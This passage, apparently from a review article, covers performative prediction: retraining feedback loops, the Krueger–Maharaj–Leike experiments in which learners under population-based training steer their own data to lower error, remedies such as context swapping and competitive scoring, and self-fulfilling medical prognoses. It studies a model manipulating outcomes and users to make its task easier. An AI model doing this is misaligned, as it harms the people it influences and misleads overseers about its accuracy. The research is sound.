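| 5 | 0.39 | 1.49 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 5.19 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 0.40 | none | 0.25 |

The signal survives because each round adds it again, while what remains from earlier rounds shrinks by the factor $b/(1+d)$. Suppose the first model ranks two videos in the wrong order, predicting 0 for one with a signal of 1 and 1 for another with a signal of 0.5. With $b=1.2$ and $d=1$, the better video overtakes the other at the fifth retraining, and their predictions eventually settle at 0.25 and 0.125. Without the penalty, the worse video stays ahead and its lead grows without limit.

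Repeated retraining can recover a weak signal, but it may take many rounds. Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality. Retraining eventually settles on quality even without a penalty, but each round removes only a tenth of the error remaining from the first model, so it takes 22 retrainings to remove nine tenths of the original error.

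Hardt claims only that the signal's direction survives, meaning the relative sizes of the predictions. In the last column of the table, the model predicts 0.25, but the average outcome is $0.2+1.2\times0.25=0.5$, twice the prediction. This error is acceptable for a video platform that only needs a ranking, but not for a lender that needs to know how many borrowers will default.

Hardt proposes to recover the size by estimating $b$ from three successive models. In the last column, the first two changes are 0.06 and 0.036. Their ratio is 0.6, and multiplying it by $1+d=2$ gives $b=1.2$. The owner can then calculate the model that would be stable without a penalty, $c f^*/(1-b)$. This works well when $b$ is below 1. At $b=1.2$ the result is $-1$, which comes true in the algebra, since $0.2-1.2=-1$, but ranks the videos in reverse. For rankings, Hardt suggests instead rescaling all predictions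 to a fixed overall size after each round, which needs no penalty. The rescaled predictions approach the signal's direction for any positive $b$, unless they start exactly opposite to it, but they do so more slowly as $b$ grows relative to $c$.

The ranking is also less reliable if some cases respond more strongly than others, which Hardt's formulas allow for. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and $b=0.5$, and another has a signal of 0.8 and $b=0.7$. Without a penalty they settle at 0.40 and 0.53, so the worse video ranks higher because promotion helps it more. A penalty of $d=1$ restores the right order, at 0.133 and 0.123. Heavier penalties make the ranking depend more on the signal and less on the feedback, but they also push every prediction towards zero. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that in general, adding regularization to force convergence can eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

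*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) finds a similar benefit when the outside influence comes as a separate share of the data. If the model can't affect half of the cases, retraining tolerates a response twice as strong as the 2020 theorem allows. The benefit depends on the outside data changing slowly, because a model retrained on the last round's data always lags behind.

Hardt assumes that the model can change how often each kind of case appears but never eliminates a kind entirely. A lender that stops approving a group breaks this assumption, as does a service whose dissatisfied users all leave. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies the lender's situation and shows that retraining only on cases with observed outcomes can undermine the guarantee of reaching a stable model.

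### Retraining that makes an outcome certain

Hardt's formula lets watch time grow without limit, but a probability can't exceed 100%. He shows that the same rule can hold for yes/no outcomes when probabilities are expressed as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where 50% is 0, 88% is about 2 and 12% is about $-2$. The owner trains with the logarithmic loss and no penalty.

With $c f^*=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, the log-odds settle at 0.4, so the event ends up with a probability of 60% whatever the first model predicted. With $b=1.2$, the log-odds keep growing, as the middle column of the table shows. Starting from 50%, the prediction reaches 82% after five retrainings and 99.4% after ten, and the event's actual probability rises with it. Entropy falls from about 1 bit to less than 0.05, and measured error heads towards zero. This happens without anyone trying to steer the outcome, because each model is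 just the best fit to the latest data.

The first model's prediction also determines which outcome becomes nearly certain. If it gives the same event a probability of 12%, the log-odds go from $-2$ to $-2.2$, then $-2.44$, and the event almost stops happening, even though the signal slightly favours it. If the first prediction were above 27%, the probability would instead rise towards 1. Across many cases, some may go to 0 and others to 1, so the dataset can still contain both labels. This follows from Hardt's formula, but only if people keep responding just as strongly as predictions become extreme.

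### When predictions replace outcomes

A simulation of house prices shows how uncertainty can disappear from the records when people copy the model. In *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, Khritankov (2021) trained price models on 30% of a well-known dataset of Boston homes. For each further home, a simulated user either ignored the model's estimate and kept the real price or set a new price close to the estimate. The new record replaced the oldest one. The program retrained the model at regular intervals, each time holding back a quarter of the current records to test it.

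Usage is the probability that a user relies on the estimate, and adherence controls how far the new price strays from it. Khritankov set the variance of the new price around the estimate to the adherence value times the model's mean squared error, so despite the name, a low adherence value means that users follow the estimate closely.

When most users followed the estimates closely, the share of price variation that the model explained on the held-back records rose towards 100%. A simple linear model started out worse than a more flexible one but scored higher after several rounds. When fewer than half of users relied on the estimates, the score could stall or fall. Testing on the held-back quarter didn't guard against the problem, because it came from the same altered records as the training data. Khritankov suggests tracking the score of a simple baseline model, because that score shouldn't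 improve over time unless the data have changed.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, ask where such a process ends. They follow the distribution of the errors, meaning the recorded outcomes minus the predictions. Write $f_t(x)$ for the density of errors of size $x$ after $t$ steps. For a single outcome, their main theorem assumes that

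$$f_t(x) \le \psi_t\,|g(\psi_t x)|$$

for some fixed function $g$ with a finite integral and some sequence of scaling factors $\psi_t$. Doubling $\psi_t$ makes the curve on the right half as wide and twice as tall. If $\psi_t$ grows without limit, the errors concentrate in a spike at zero, so predictions and outcomes agree. If $\psi_t$ shrinks to zero, the errors spread out until any fixed range contains almost none of them. If the curve only changes scale and $\psi_t$ levels off, the distribution of errors stops changing.

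Much of the theorem's conclusion is already in its assumption, since errors bounded by a curve that narrows to a spike must also narrow to a spike. The theorem doesn't derive $\psi_t$ from usage or adherence, which enter only in the experiments. Those used two synthetic datasets of 2,000 cases and three versions of linear regression.

| Usage | Adherence value | What happened to the errors |
|---|---|---|
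| 1 | 0 | Concentrated at zero |
| 1 | 3 | Spread out ever more widely |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Stayed about the same |

A rough calculation explains all three rows. Let $V_0$ be the model's original squared error, $p$ the usage and $s$ the adherence value. If the model goes on predicting untouched outcomes as well as before, then after users have replaced a full set of records the squared error goes from $V$ to

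$$(1-p)V_0 + p\,s\,V.$$

The first row gives zero, the second triples the error each time, and the third leaves it at about 99% of its original level.

The calculation also casts doubt on how general the two extremes are. Veprikov and colleagues found that the spread of errors either fell or rose for nearly every combination of usage and adherence, and took this as support for the theorem. But the spread can fall without reaching zero. If 70% of users copy the prediction exactly and 30% ignore it, the squared error should level off at about 30% of its starting value, because the users who ignore the prediction keep adding real outcomes to the data.

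Outcomes can still vary after a model's prediction errors have all fallen to zero. If a model explains 80% of the variation in house prices and everyone then copies its estimates, the unexplained 20% disappears, but large houses still cost more than small ones. Prices can also be wrong even when the model predicts them perfectly. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which the algorithm underestimates its own error and sellers rely on it too much. Sale prices can then lose all connection with what buyers would have paid without the algorithm.

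### Why both results can be right

Hardt's retraining recovers an outside signal, but in experiments by Veprikov and colleagues, the errors can vanish because the model's own predictions have replaced the data. Both results can hold because Hardt tracks the average outcome for each kind of case, while Veprikov and colleagues track the spread of outcomes around the predictions.

Suppose 90% of users copy the prediction exactly and 10% ignore it. The average outcome is then 0.1 times the true average plus 0.9 times the prediction, which is Hardt's rule with $c=0.1$ and $b=0.9$. Retraining brings the prediction to the true average, since $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$. Because nine in ten recorded outcomes equal the prediction, the squared error at that point is only a tenth of what it would be if nobody copied. Copying therefore removes most of the unpredictability from the outcomes even though the prediction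 ends up correct.

If the last 10% also start copying, $c$ becomes 0 and $b$ becomes 1. No outside signal remains, and every model is stable. The errors vanish even if the model was wrong when the last independent user started copying. A small group of people who ignore the predictions therefore matters a great deal for whether the average is right, but does little to keep the outcomes varied.

None of this work measures a deployed system. Hardt's convergence results are theorems, mostly about retraining with unlimited data, and he doesn't estimate $b$ or $c$ for any real platform. The housing-market paper tests only some parts of its model against data from Zillow, an American property site. Veprikov and colleagues call their designs strong simplifications and concede that real users' trust may change over time or depend on the prediction itself. That could matter a lot, because sellers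 who follow an estimate only when it looks reasonable are most likely to set a price independently when the estimate is badly wrong. Veprikov and Khritankov (2025), in *On the Properties of the Limit Set*, study when long-run predictions from a simple system carry over to one with transformed features, which might eventually help with more complex systems. To apply any of these results, a system's owner would need to know how often people follow the predictions and what they would have done otherwise, but ordinary records contain only what people did.

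## When a learning algorithm discovers that it can make its task easier

Ordinary retraining doesn't reward a model for exaggerating, but that is because of the training method, not the goal of low error. A different method with the same goal can teach a model to reduce its error by steering the data to be easier to predict.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this on small models in simulated environments. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for any change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data. The change can be welcome, as with the collision alarm mentioned earlier. They were concerned about a learner that improves its score by changing the data instead of making better predictions, as its designers wanted.

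### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose a news site trains a model to predict clicks, and some readers are easier to predict than others. Driving away the unpredictable readers would raise the model's accuracy, which creates an incentive to do so. The incentive is hidden if training only compares each prediction with the click that followed, because that comparison doesn't depend on who visits next month. The site reveals the incentive if it runs many versions for a month and keeps the most accurate ones. Even then, the surviving versions may not drive unpredictable readers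 away, perhaps because they have too little data to learn which articles would do so.

A learner may behave well only because it is too weak to exploit an incentive, so its good behaviour doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tasks so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these tasks unit tests, after the short checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

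### A wrong forecast that pays off one step later

In the first test, the learner has no inputs and forecasts two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero, so the unbiased forecast for each is zero. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is always exactly zero at the next step.

If both variances are 1, an honest learner's two squared errors add up to an expected $1+1=2$ per step. A learner that always forecasts just above 0.5 for the second number has an expected error of about $1+0.5^2=1.25$ on that number. Its total is about 2.25 on the first step, which is worse than the honest learner's, because its forecast doesn't remove the error on the first number until the next step. From then on, its total is about 1.25 per step.

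Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, repeatedly adjusts each parameter to lower the error on the latest observations. For a forecast $\hat{y}_2$ of the second number, the slope of the squared error is $2(\hat{y}_2-y_2)$. This averages $2\hat{y}_2$ because $y_2$ averages zero, so the adjustments pull the forecast towards zero. The slope does not include the forecast's effect on the next step's variance. Even a gradient that included the next step would not help here, because raising the forecast has no benefit until it passes 0.5.

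Population-based training can find the benefit without a slope. Engineers use this method to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each nudge. It trains many learners in parallel and ranks them after a fixed number of steps, called the interval. It then replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly alters every learner's settings. The copies include the learners' parameters, which in this test are the forecasts themselves.

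Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their error on the last step of each interval. A learner that had forecast more than 0.5 on the previous step tended to do well, because its first number was then exactly zero. Selection could therefore spread the behaviour even though gradient descent never favoured it.

The first such learners can arise by chance. If each update moves the forecast halfway to the latest observation, the forecast fluctuates enough to be above 0.5 almost a fifth of the time, but this practically never happens if each update covers only 1% of the distance. The learners in the experiment started with learning rates between 0.01 and 1, so some forecasts fluctuated much more than others.

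The learners almost never exploited the loophole without population-based training, but often did when it was used with large populations. A larger population is more likely to contain a lucky outlier, and shorter intervals between rounds of selection give more chances to copy it. The loss function was the same in every case, so adding a common tuning method was enough to change what the learners did.

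### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second test uses reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and receives rewards. The learner plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always repeats the learner's previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

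Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Constant defection averages −0.5 per round and constant cooperation averages 0. The experimenters set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the learner gives up reward now to make the next round easier.

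Plain training led to defection, while population-based training with large populations often led to cooperation, even with an interval of one step, when selection depended on a single round's reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is usually in the better row of the table. A learner that starts defecting earns 0.5 in the first round but −0.5 after that, which is less than the 0 that steady cooperators earn.

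Krueger and colleagues tested two possible causes of cooperation separately. They first replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, which shows that a longer time horizon can be enough to produce it.

They then removed the outer algorithm and used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that tends to repeat its last move usually gets −0.5 when it defects, because it also defected the time before, and 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the time before. Its estimates therefore combine the effect of the current action with the effect of the previous one. In 10 of 30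 runs, the two estimates stayed close and the learner cooperated most of the time.

The experimenters contrived the starting conditions to get this result. They gave the learner one invented memory of defecting after a defection, and set its previous move to cooperation. Without these changes, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner can develop the behaviour without any selection between learners, but not that this is common.

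### A simulated news recommender

The third experiment was closer to a real application. It had ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrived, a small neural network chose the top article, and the user clicked on an article according to their interests. Users of that type became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked the top article, and their interest in its topic always grew.

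Krueger and colleagues built their simulation so that every recommender changed its audience, then tested whether population-based training would make the changes faster or larger. They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, replacing the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps, and compared them with 20 trials without copying.

With copying, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The ten types were about equally common at first, so the mix of users lost nearly all of its 3.3 bits of entropy. These results come from a simulation whose rules made it possible for measured error and variety to both fall.

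Faster learning could explain some of the difference, since a better recommender also pleases its users more, so Krueger and colleagues compared the changes at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with copying caused larger changes than the others, but at low accuracy they caused smaller ones. This suggests that only fairly strong learners exploited the incentive. However, a more uniform audience also raises accuracy, so two recommenders with the same accuracy may differ in skill, and the comparison isn't conclusive. The pattern depended on user types being about equally common at first and on the audience changing faster than individual interests.

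### Rotating learners among environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each to another copy after every step. In the first test, a learner that forecasts just above 0.5 still adds 0.25 to its own error, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection favours learners that don't manipulate.

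Rotation reduced manipulation to nearly the level of plain training in both unit tests, and in every Q-learning run it prevented learners from becoming mostly cooperative. It worked less well in the prisoner's dilemma with only ten learners and an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, rotating recommenders among copies of the audience didn't noticeably slow or reduce the audience's changes under population-based training. Without population-based training, rotation mainly made learning harder. The copies started with the same users but diverged, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience then had to serve a different one. Rotation also can't prevent changes that every recommender causes. It only stops a learner from benefiting from the changes it causes, and only if the copies don't affect one another, which would be hard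 to arrange on a platform whose users talk to each other.

### Which training methods find the gain

Oesterheld and colleagues explain more generally which methods lead to honest forecasts and which lead to steering. For a yes/no event and squared error, the slope of the expected error is

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{error}}{dq}=2\,(q-p(q))+p'(q)\,(1-2q).$$

The first term comes from the gap between the forecast $q$ and the event's resulting probability $p(q)$. The second comes from the forecast's influence on the event. Gradient descent on observed outcomes follows only the first term, because it treats each outcome as fixed. If it converges, it therefore settles on an honest forecast, where $q = p(q)$. In the earlier example with a natural rate of 60% and a response of 0.3, the first term is zero at a forecast of 60%, but the second is −0.06. A method that followed both terms would raise the forecast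 to 67.5%.

Several common learning methods favor both forecasting accurately and influencing the outcome to make it easier to forecast, even if no one intends this. Policy-gradient methods try forecasts at random and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Q-learning can estimate the average score of each possible forecast. Both use the scores that forecasts actually earned, which include the effect of any influence the forecasts had on the outcome. An engineer who compares learning algorithms by their total score over a whole run will also tend to pick one that steers outcomes.

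Even with these methods, a weak incentive may be too hard to detect. Steering lowers the error by only about 0.002 in this example, while the error on a single event typically varies by 0.1 or more. Someone comparing the honest forecast with the best one would need about 30,000 independent trials of each before the difference reached two standard errors. In Perdomo's example, where the errors are 0.25 and 0.01, a handful of trials would usually be enough.

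*Joint Scoring Rules* describes other ways a model could come to steer what it predicts, without an outer algorithm. A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might start to exploit its influence once deployed, if what it learned generalises that way. Economic competition could also select for steering, for example if customers keep switching to the forecaster with the best record.

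Searches found no tests of these routes on current models from 2025 or 2026. The experimental evidence that learners find such strategies unprompted therefore comes mainly from the tiny models of 2020. It shows that the training method matters, but we can't infer from it how often large modern systems behave this way.

### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

When several forecasts would each come true if announced, gradient descent settles on one of them, depending on where it started. A forecaster that maximises its score chooses among them, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it never chooses a weighted average of the others. In the earlier bank-run example, this rules out the 60% forecast, because it lies between the other two, 10% and 90%.

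Their scores for nearly honest yes/no forecasts, described earlier, don't remove this preference. The stakes in these scores grow exponentially with the forecast, so the forecaster prefers the highest forecast that comes true, which is about 90% in the bank-run example. A mirror-image score would make the forecaster prefer 10%, but then the score's designer is choosing the outcome.

The exponential stakes also make training harder. Suppose the public moves 30% of the way towards any forecast and the forecaster must be honest to within one percentage point. The score then penalizes a small mistake near a probability of two thirds about 150 times as much as the same mistake near one half, so a model trained this way might predict poorly around one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with a tight guarantee of this kind must have very uneven penalties.

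### Making forecasters compete

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action removes one kind of influence but lets the forecaster affect which action is chosen. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed, and its chance of success is 50% under plan A and 25% under plan B. Only the forecast for the chosen plan is scored. Under the logarithmic score, where higher is better, an honest forecaster expects −0.69 because the manager chooses A. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance and reports B honestly, the manager chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves a general impossibility result for ordinary proper scores, even when the forecasts are conditional.

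*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes using at least two forecasters and subtracting the average score of the others from each forecaster's score. Steering the manager towards a plan that is easier to predict then gives no advantage, because it helps every forecaster equally. In one version, the manager believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one forecaster gives A a 20% chance and the other honestly gives 50%, the manager still chooses A, and the dishonest forecaster expects to score 0.22 less than its rival before the subtraction.

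The paper proves that in equilibrium, the manager chooses the best plan and gets honest forecasts for it. It also proves that no other symmetric scoring method can guarantee this. But the theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

The accompanying experiments used an artificial task with eight actions and eight outcomes. The experimenters deliberately included the forecast's effect on the decision in the training gradient, to expose the model to the incentive to steer. Under ordinary scoring, the model became most accurate on the actions taken but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's payoff stopped improving early. Competitive scoring prevented this and reduced steering in a model that had already learned it. These experiments test the remedy, but not whether a model would discover steering under normal training.

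### Removing the feedback or the choice

A more direct remedy is to keep the results of deployment out of training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on a fixed dataset and never selecting models by the consequences of their predictions. Developers couldn't choose between saved versions of a model by the error measured after launch, which rules out the kind of selection that caused the failures in 2020. Observations made after launch could be used only in the dataset for a later training run.

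That still lets one model influence its successor through the data, as in ordinary retraining. The proposal's main safety theorem also depends on assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are rare among models with similar training error and that training doesn't happen to favour them. If several forecasts would come true, separate software chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit.

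Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to leaving even that choice open. In his example, an AI system forecasts whether a startup will succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true because investors respond to them. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The set starts with the chance of success if the system gives no answer. The system then adds every probability that would result if people acted on any part of the set so far. It repeats this step, also adding any values that the process approaches but never reaches, until the set stops growing.

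For simple questions, Heitzig restricts the answer to a range. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the probability if no answer were given to the self-confirming forecast that repeated questioning would reach. In the earlier bank run example, the range would be 10% to 40% if the chance of a run without a forecast were 40%, and 70% to 90% if that chance were 70%.

Heitzig proves that this method always gives an answer and leaves the system nothing to choose. But the system must estimate how people would react to every possible answer, including ranges that nobody has announced. Proper scores for sets of probabilities are also hard to design, so developers couldn't simply train the system by rewarding accurate ranges. A range of 10% to 40% also gives depositors less to act on than a single number.

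## Medical predictions that bring about the outcome they forecast

A doctor's forecast can come true because the doctor acts on it, even without a learning algorithm. During a cardiac arrest the brain goes without oxygen, and many patients whose hearts restart arrive in intensive care in a coma. Doctors estimate the brain damage from reflexes, scans, electrical recordings and blood tests. If the prognosis is poor, they and the family often decide to withdraw life support. The patient dies, and the hospital records a poor prognosis followed by a poor outcome.

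*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two possibilities when doctors withdraw treatment because of a poor prognosis. The patient might have recovered with continued treatment, in which case the prognosis changed the outcome. Or the patient would have had a poor outcome anyway, and the prognosis changed only how it came about. The record is the same in both cases. A wrongly hopeful prognosis, by contrast, is revealed when treatment continues and the patient doesn't recover. Mertens and colleagues accept that withdrawing treatment can be a reasonable decision under uncertainty, but they object that nobody can learn from it whether the prognosis was right.

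### How a bad test gets a perfect record

Suppose 100 patients are in a coma, and 40 of them would recover if treatment continued. A test flags patients it predicts will not recover. It correctly flags 48 of the 60 who wouldn't, but wrongly flags 8 of the 40 who would, so its false-positive rate is 20%.

Now suppose doctors withdraw life support from all 56 flagged patients, and all of them die. Of the other 44, 32 recover and 12 don't. A researcher who later checks the test against these records finds that it flagged none of the 32 patients who recovered, so its measured false-positive rate is zero.

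It would be zero for any test the doctors obeyed in this way, including a coin toss:

| Test | Potential survivors flagged | True false-positive rate | Recorded recoveries | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 of 40 | 5% | 38 | 0% |
| Mediocre | 8 of 40 | 20% | 32 | 0% |
| Coin toss | 20 of 40 | 50% | 20 | 0% |

The records can mislead even if doctors don't always follow the test. If they had continued treating a quarter of the flagged patients, chosen at random, two of the eight wrongly flagged patients would have recovered. The measured rate would then be 2 in 34, or 6%, which is still less than a third of the true rate.

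These errors also distort evaluations of new tests. Suppose researchers try out a perfect test on the same 100 patients without showing anyone its results. It correctly predicts that the eight wrongly flagged patients could recover, but they died after the old test flagged them, so the perfect test appears to have made eight mistakes. A new test that copied the old one would appear to have missed no recoveries. Mertens and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen when engineers train a model on brain recordings paired with patients' outcomes, because the model learns the doctors' past judgments along with the biology.

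They also describe a pressure towards pessimism. Doctors regularly see patients survive with severe brain damage after a hopeful prognosis, which is distressing, but they never see which patients would have recovered after a hopeless one. A doctor who learns from experience will therefore tend to correct only the mistake of being too hopeful.

### What experts thought might have happened

Experts can still estimate what continued treatment would have done. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) collected such estimates in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, a study of 2,391 adults who were unresponsive after resuscitation and were treated at one centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome, meaning they met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive.

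The other 1,431 died with their potential for recovery uncertain. Of these, 867 died after a decision to withdraw life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included this group because doctors may have held back aggressive treatment, such as dialysis, without recording why.

The researchers recruited 38 international specialists, who met by video in groups of three or four to review each case, including the original brain scans and recordings. Each specialist then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

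| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert | All experts who reviewed the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

If each of the 913 people had exactly a 1% chance of recovery, about nine would have recovered, so the figure isn't a count of people who would have lived. It also depends on how many experts reviewed each case, since a larger panel is more likely to include an optimist. The median estimate was below 1%, and in 518 cases every expert put the chance below 1%.

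These estimates are judgments that nobody can check against actual recoveries. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had gained their expertise in the same system, where withdrawing treatment hides whether a patient would have recovered. Experts from the treating hospital gave slightly lower estimates than those from elsewhere, perhaps because they shared the views behind the original decisions, or because outsiders were less certain about how the hospital worked.

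Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The median estimate of the chance of recovery for these patients was above 50%, and no expert estimated 25% or less. The experts could therefore recognise clear recoveries, but this doesn't show that they could tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance. When they reviewed 34 of the uncertain cases again at least a year later, they mostly gave the same answers, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were accurate.

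The disagreement matters more for research than the size of any one estimate. The rate of good outcomes is 26% if a researcher counts all 1,431 uncertain cases as poor outcomes, as most studies do, and 86% if the researcher counts them all as possible recoveries. The true rate is probably far closer to 26%, but researchers can't narrow the range from the records. The study gives good reason to think that records of coma contain hidden errors, but it doesn't measure how many there are or whether they have lowered the measured error of any prognostic test.

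### Hospitals that continue treatment

Researchers can observe false positives directly where doctors rarely withdraw life support. South Korean law allows withdrawal only under tight restrictions, and at least two physicians must declare the patient's condition irreversible. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) followed 130 comatose patients at one Korean hospital, 62 of whom had a good neurological outcome six months later.

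Pupils that don't react to light and eyes that don't blink when touched are together a standard sign of a poor prognosis. Six of the 62 patients with good outcomes had shown this sign three to four days after cardiac arrest, a false-positive rate of 9.7%. If a hospital had withdrawn treatment from everyone without these reflexes, all six would have died and the measured false-positive rate would have been zero. An MRI scan had also shown widespread brain injury in one patient with a good outcome.

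The rate may even be too low for some purposes. Park and colleagues counted patients who were conscious but dependent on others as having a poor outcome, so a patient who woke with a severe disability after showing no reflexes would not be among the six. Elmer and colleagues counted such patients as having a good outcome at discharge.

Korean results don't transfer perfectly to other countries because standards of intensive care vary, as Mertens and colleagues note. Elmer and colleagues add that doctors who expect a patient to die may treat that patient less intensively, even where they never withdraw life support. The loop can therefore continue in a weaker form.

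### Delay, several tests and blinding

Guidelines try to limit premature withdrawal partly by recommending a wait, so that sedatives can wear off and patients have time to wake. In the Pittsburgh data, half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake, and a quarter took more than 91. But a quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis happened within 37 hours of the arrest, when most of the eventual survivors were still unconscious. Elmer and colleagues report that early withdrawal against recommendations is also common elsewhere.

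Another safeguard is to require agreement between tests. Park and colleagues describe the 2021 European guideline as combining at least two abnormal results out of six kinds of test. Every combination they tried had a false-positive rate of zero in their own patients, but they had few patients. The best-performing combination was absent reflexes, a high level of a blood marker and widespread injury on MRI, and the data for it are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Requiring several tests also doesn't remove the bias from the records. If doctors withdraw treatment whenever two tests agree, the pair will have a measured false-positive rate of zero, just as a single test would if doctors acted on it alone.

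Researchers can also hide a new test's results from the treating doctors, so that the test can't cause the deaths that seem to confirm it. This can be difficult, because a recording that helps to predict recovery may also reveal seizures that doctors need to treat. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported such blinding. Blinding also doesn't remove errors that older tests have already put into the outcomes, as the earlier example of the perfect test showed.

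Leaving out every patient whose life support doctors withdrew changes who is in the study. Rohaut, Calligaris and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients*, assessed patients with various brain injuries at a French hospital. Their prognoses were 66.1% accurate when they used fewer than six kinds of assessment and 84.3% accurate when they used six or more. Excluding the patients who had treatment withdrawn, and a few for whom the decision was unknown, lowered these figures to 50% and 73.5%.

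The drop in accuracy doesn't measure self-fulfilment. Withdrawal was most common after a poor prognosis, so leaving these patients out removes many pessimistic forecasts that came true. Accuracy would fall even if all those forecasts would have come true without withdrawal. A more secure finding is that using more kinds of assessment improved accuracy in both comparisons.

### A harmful policy that raises AUC

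Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a prediction model can make patients worse off while its AUC rises. Most hospitals judge prediction models by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

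In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is now withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit and giving it only to those who don't.

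To see what happens to the AUC, suppose that half the patients have the slow-growing kind of tumour and that radiotherapy has no effect on it.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Average squared error of the original model | 0.24 | 0.22 |
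| Irreducible uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months. The model already ranked these patients lower, so their deaths widen the gap between the groups and make the ranking look better. The model is unchanged and its forecast of 40% for fast-growing tumours is now wrong, but its squared error still falls. In this example, the extra deaths make each patient's outcome less uncertain, which lowers the squared error by more than the wrong forecast raises it.

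The theorem holds under restrictive conditions. The model uses one yes/no feature, such as fast or slow growth, to predict a yes/no outcome. Before the model arrived, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a cut-off. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither outcome is certain in either group. If the treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome, the AUC can't fall. If it always lowers that probability, the AUC must fall. Whether this is good or bad depends on what the model predicts and on what doctors did before:

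| Whom doctors treat under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

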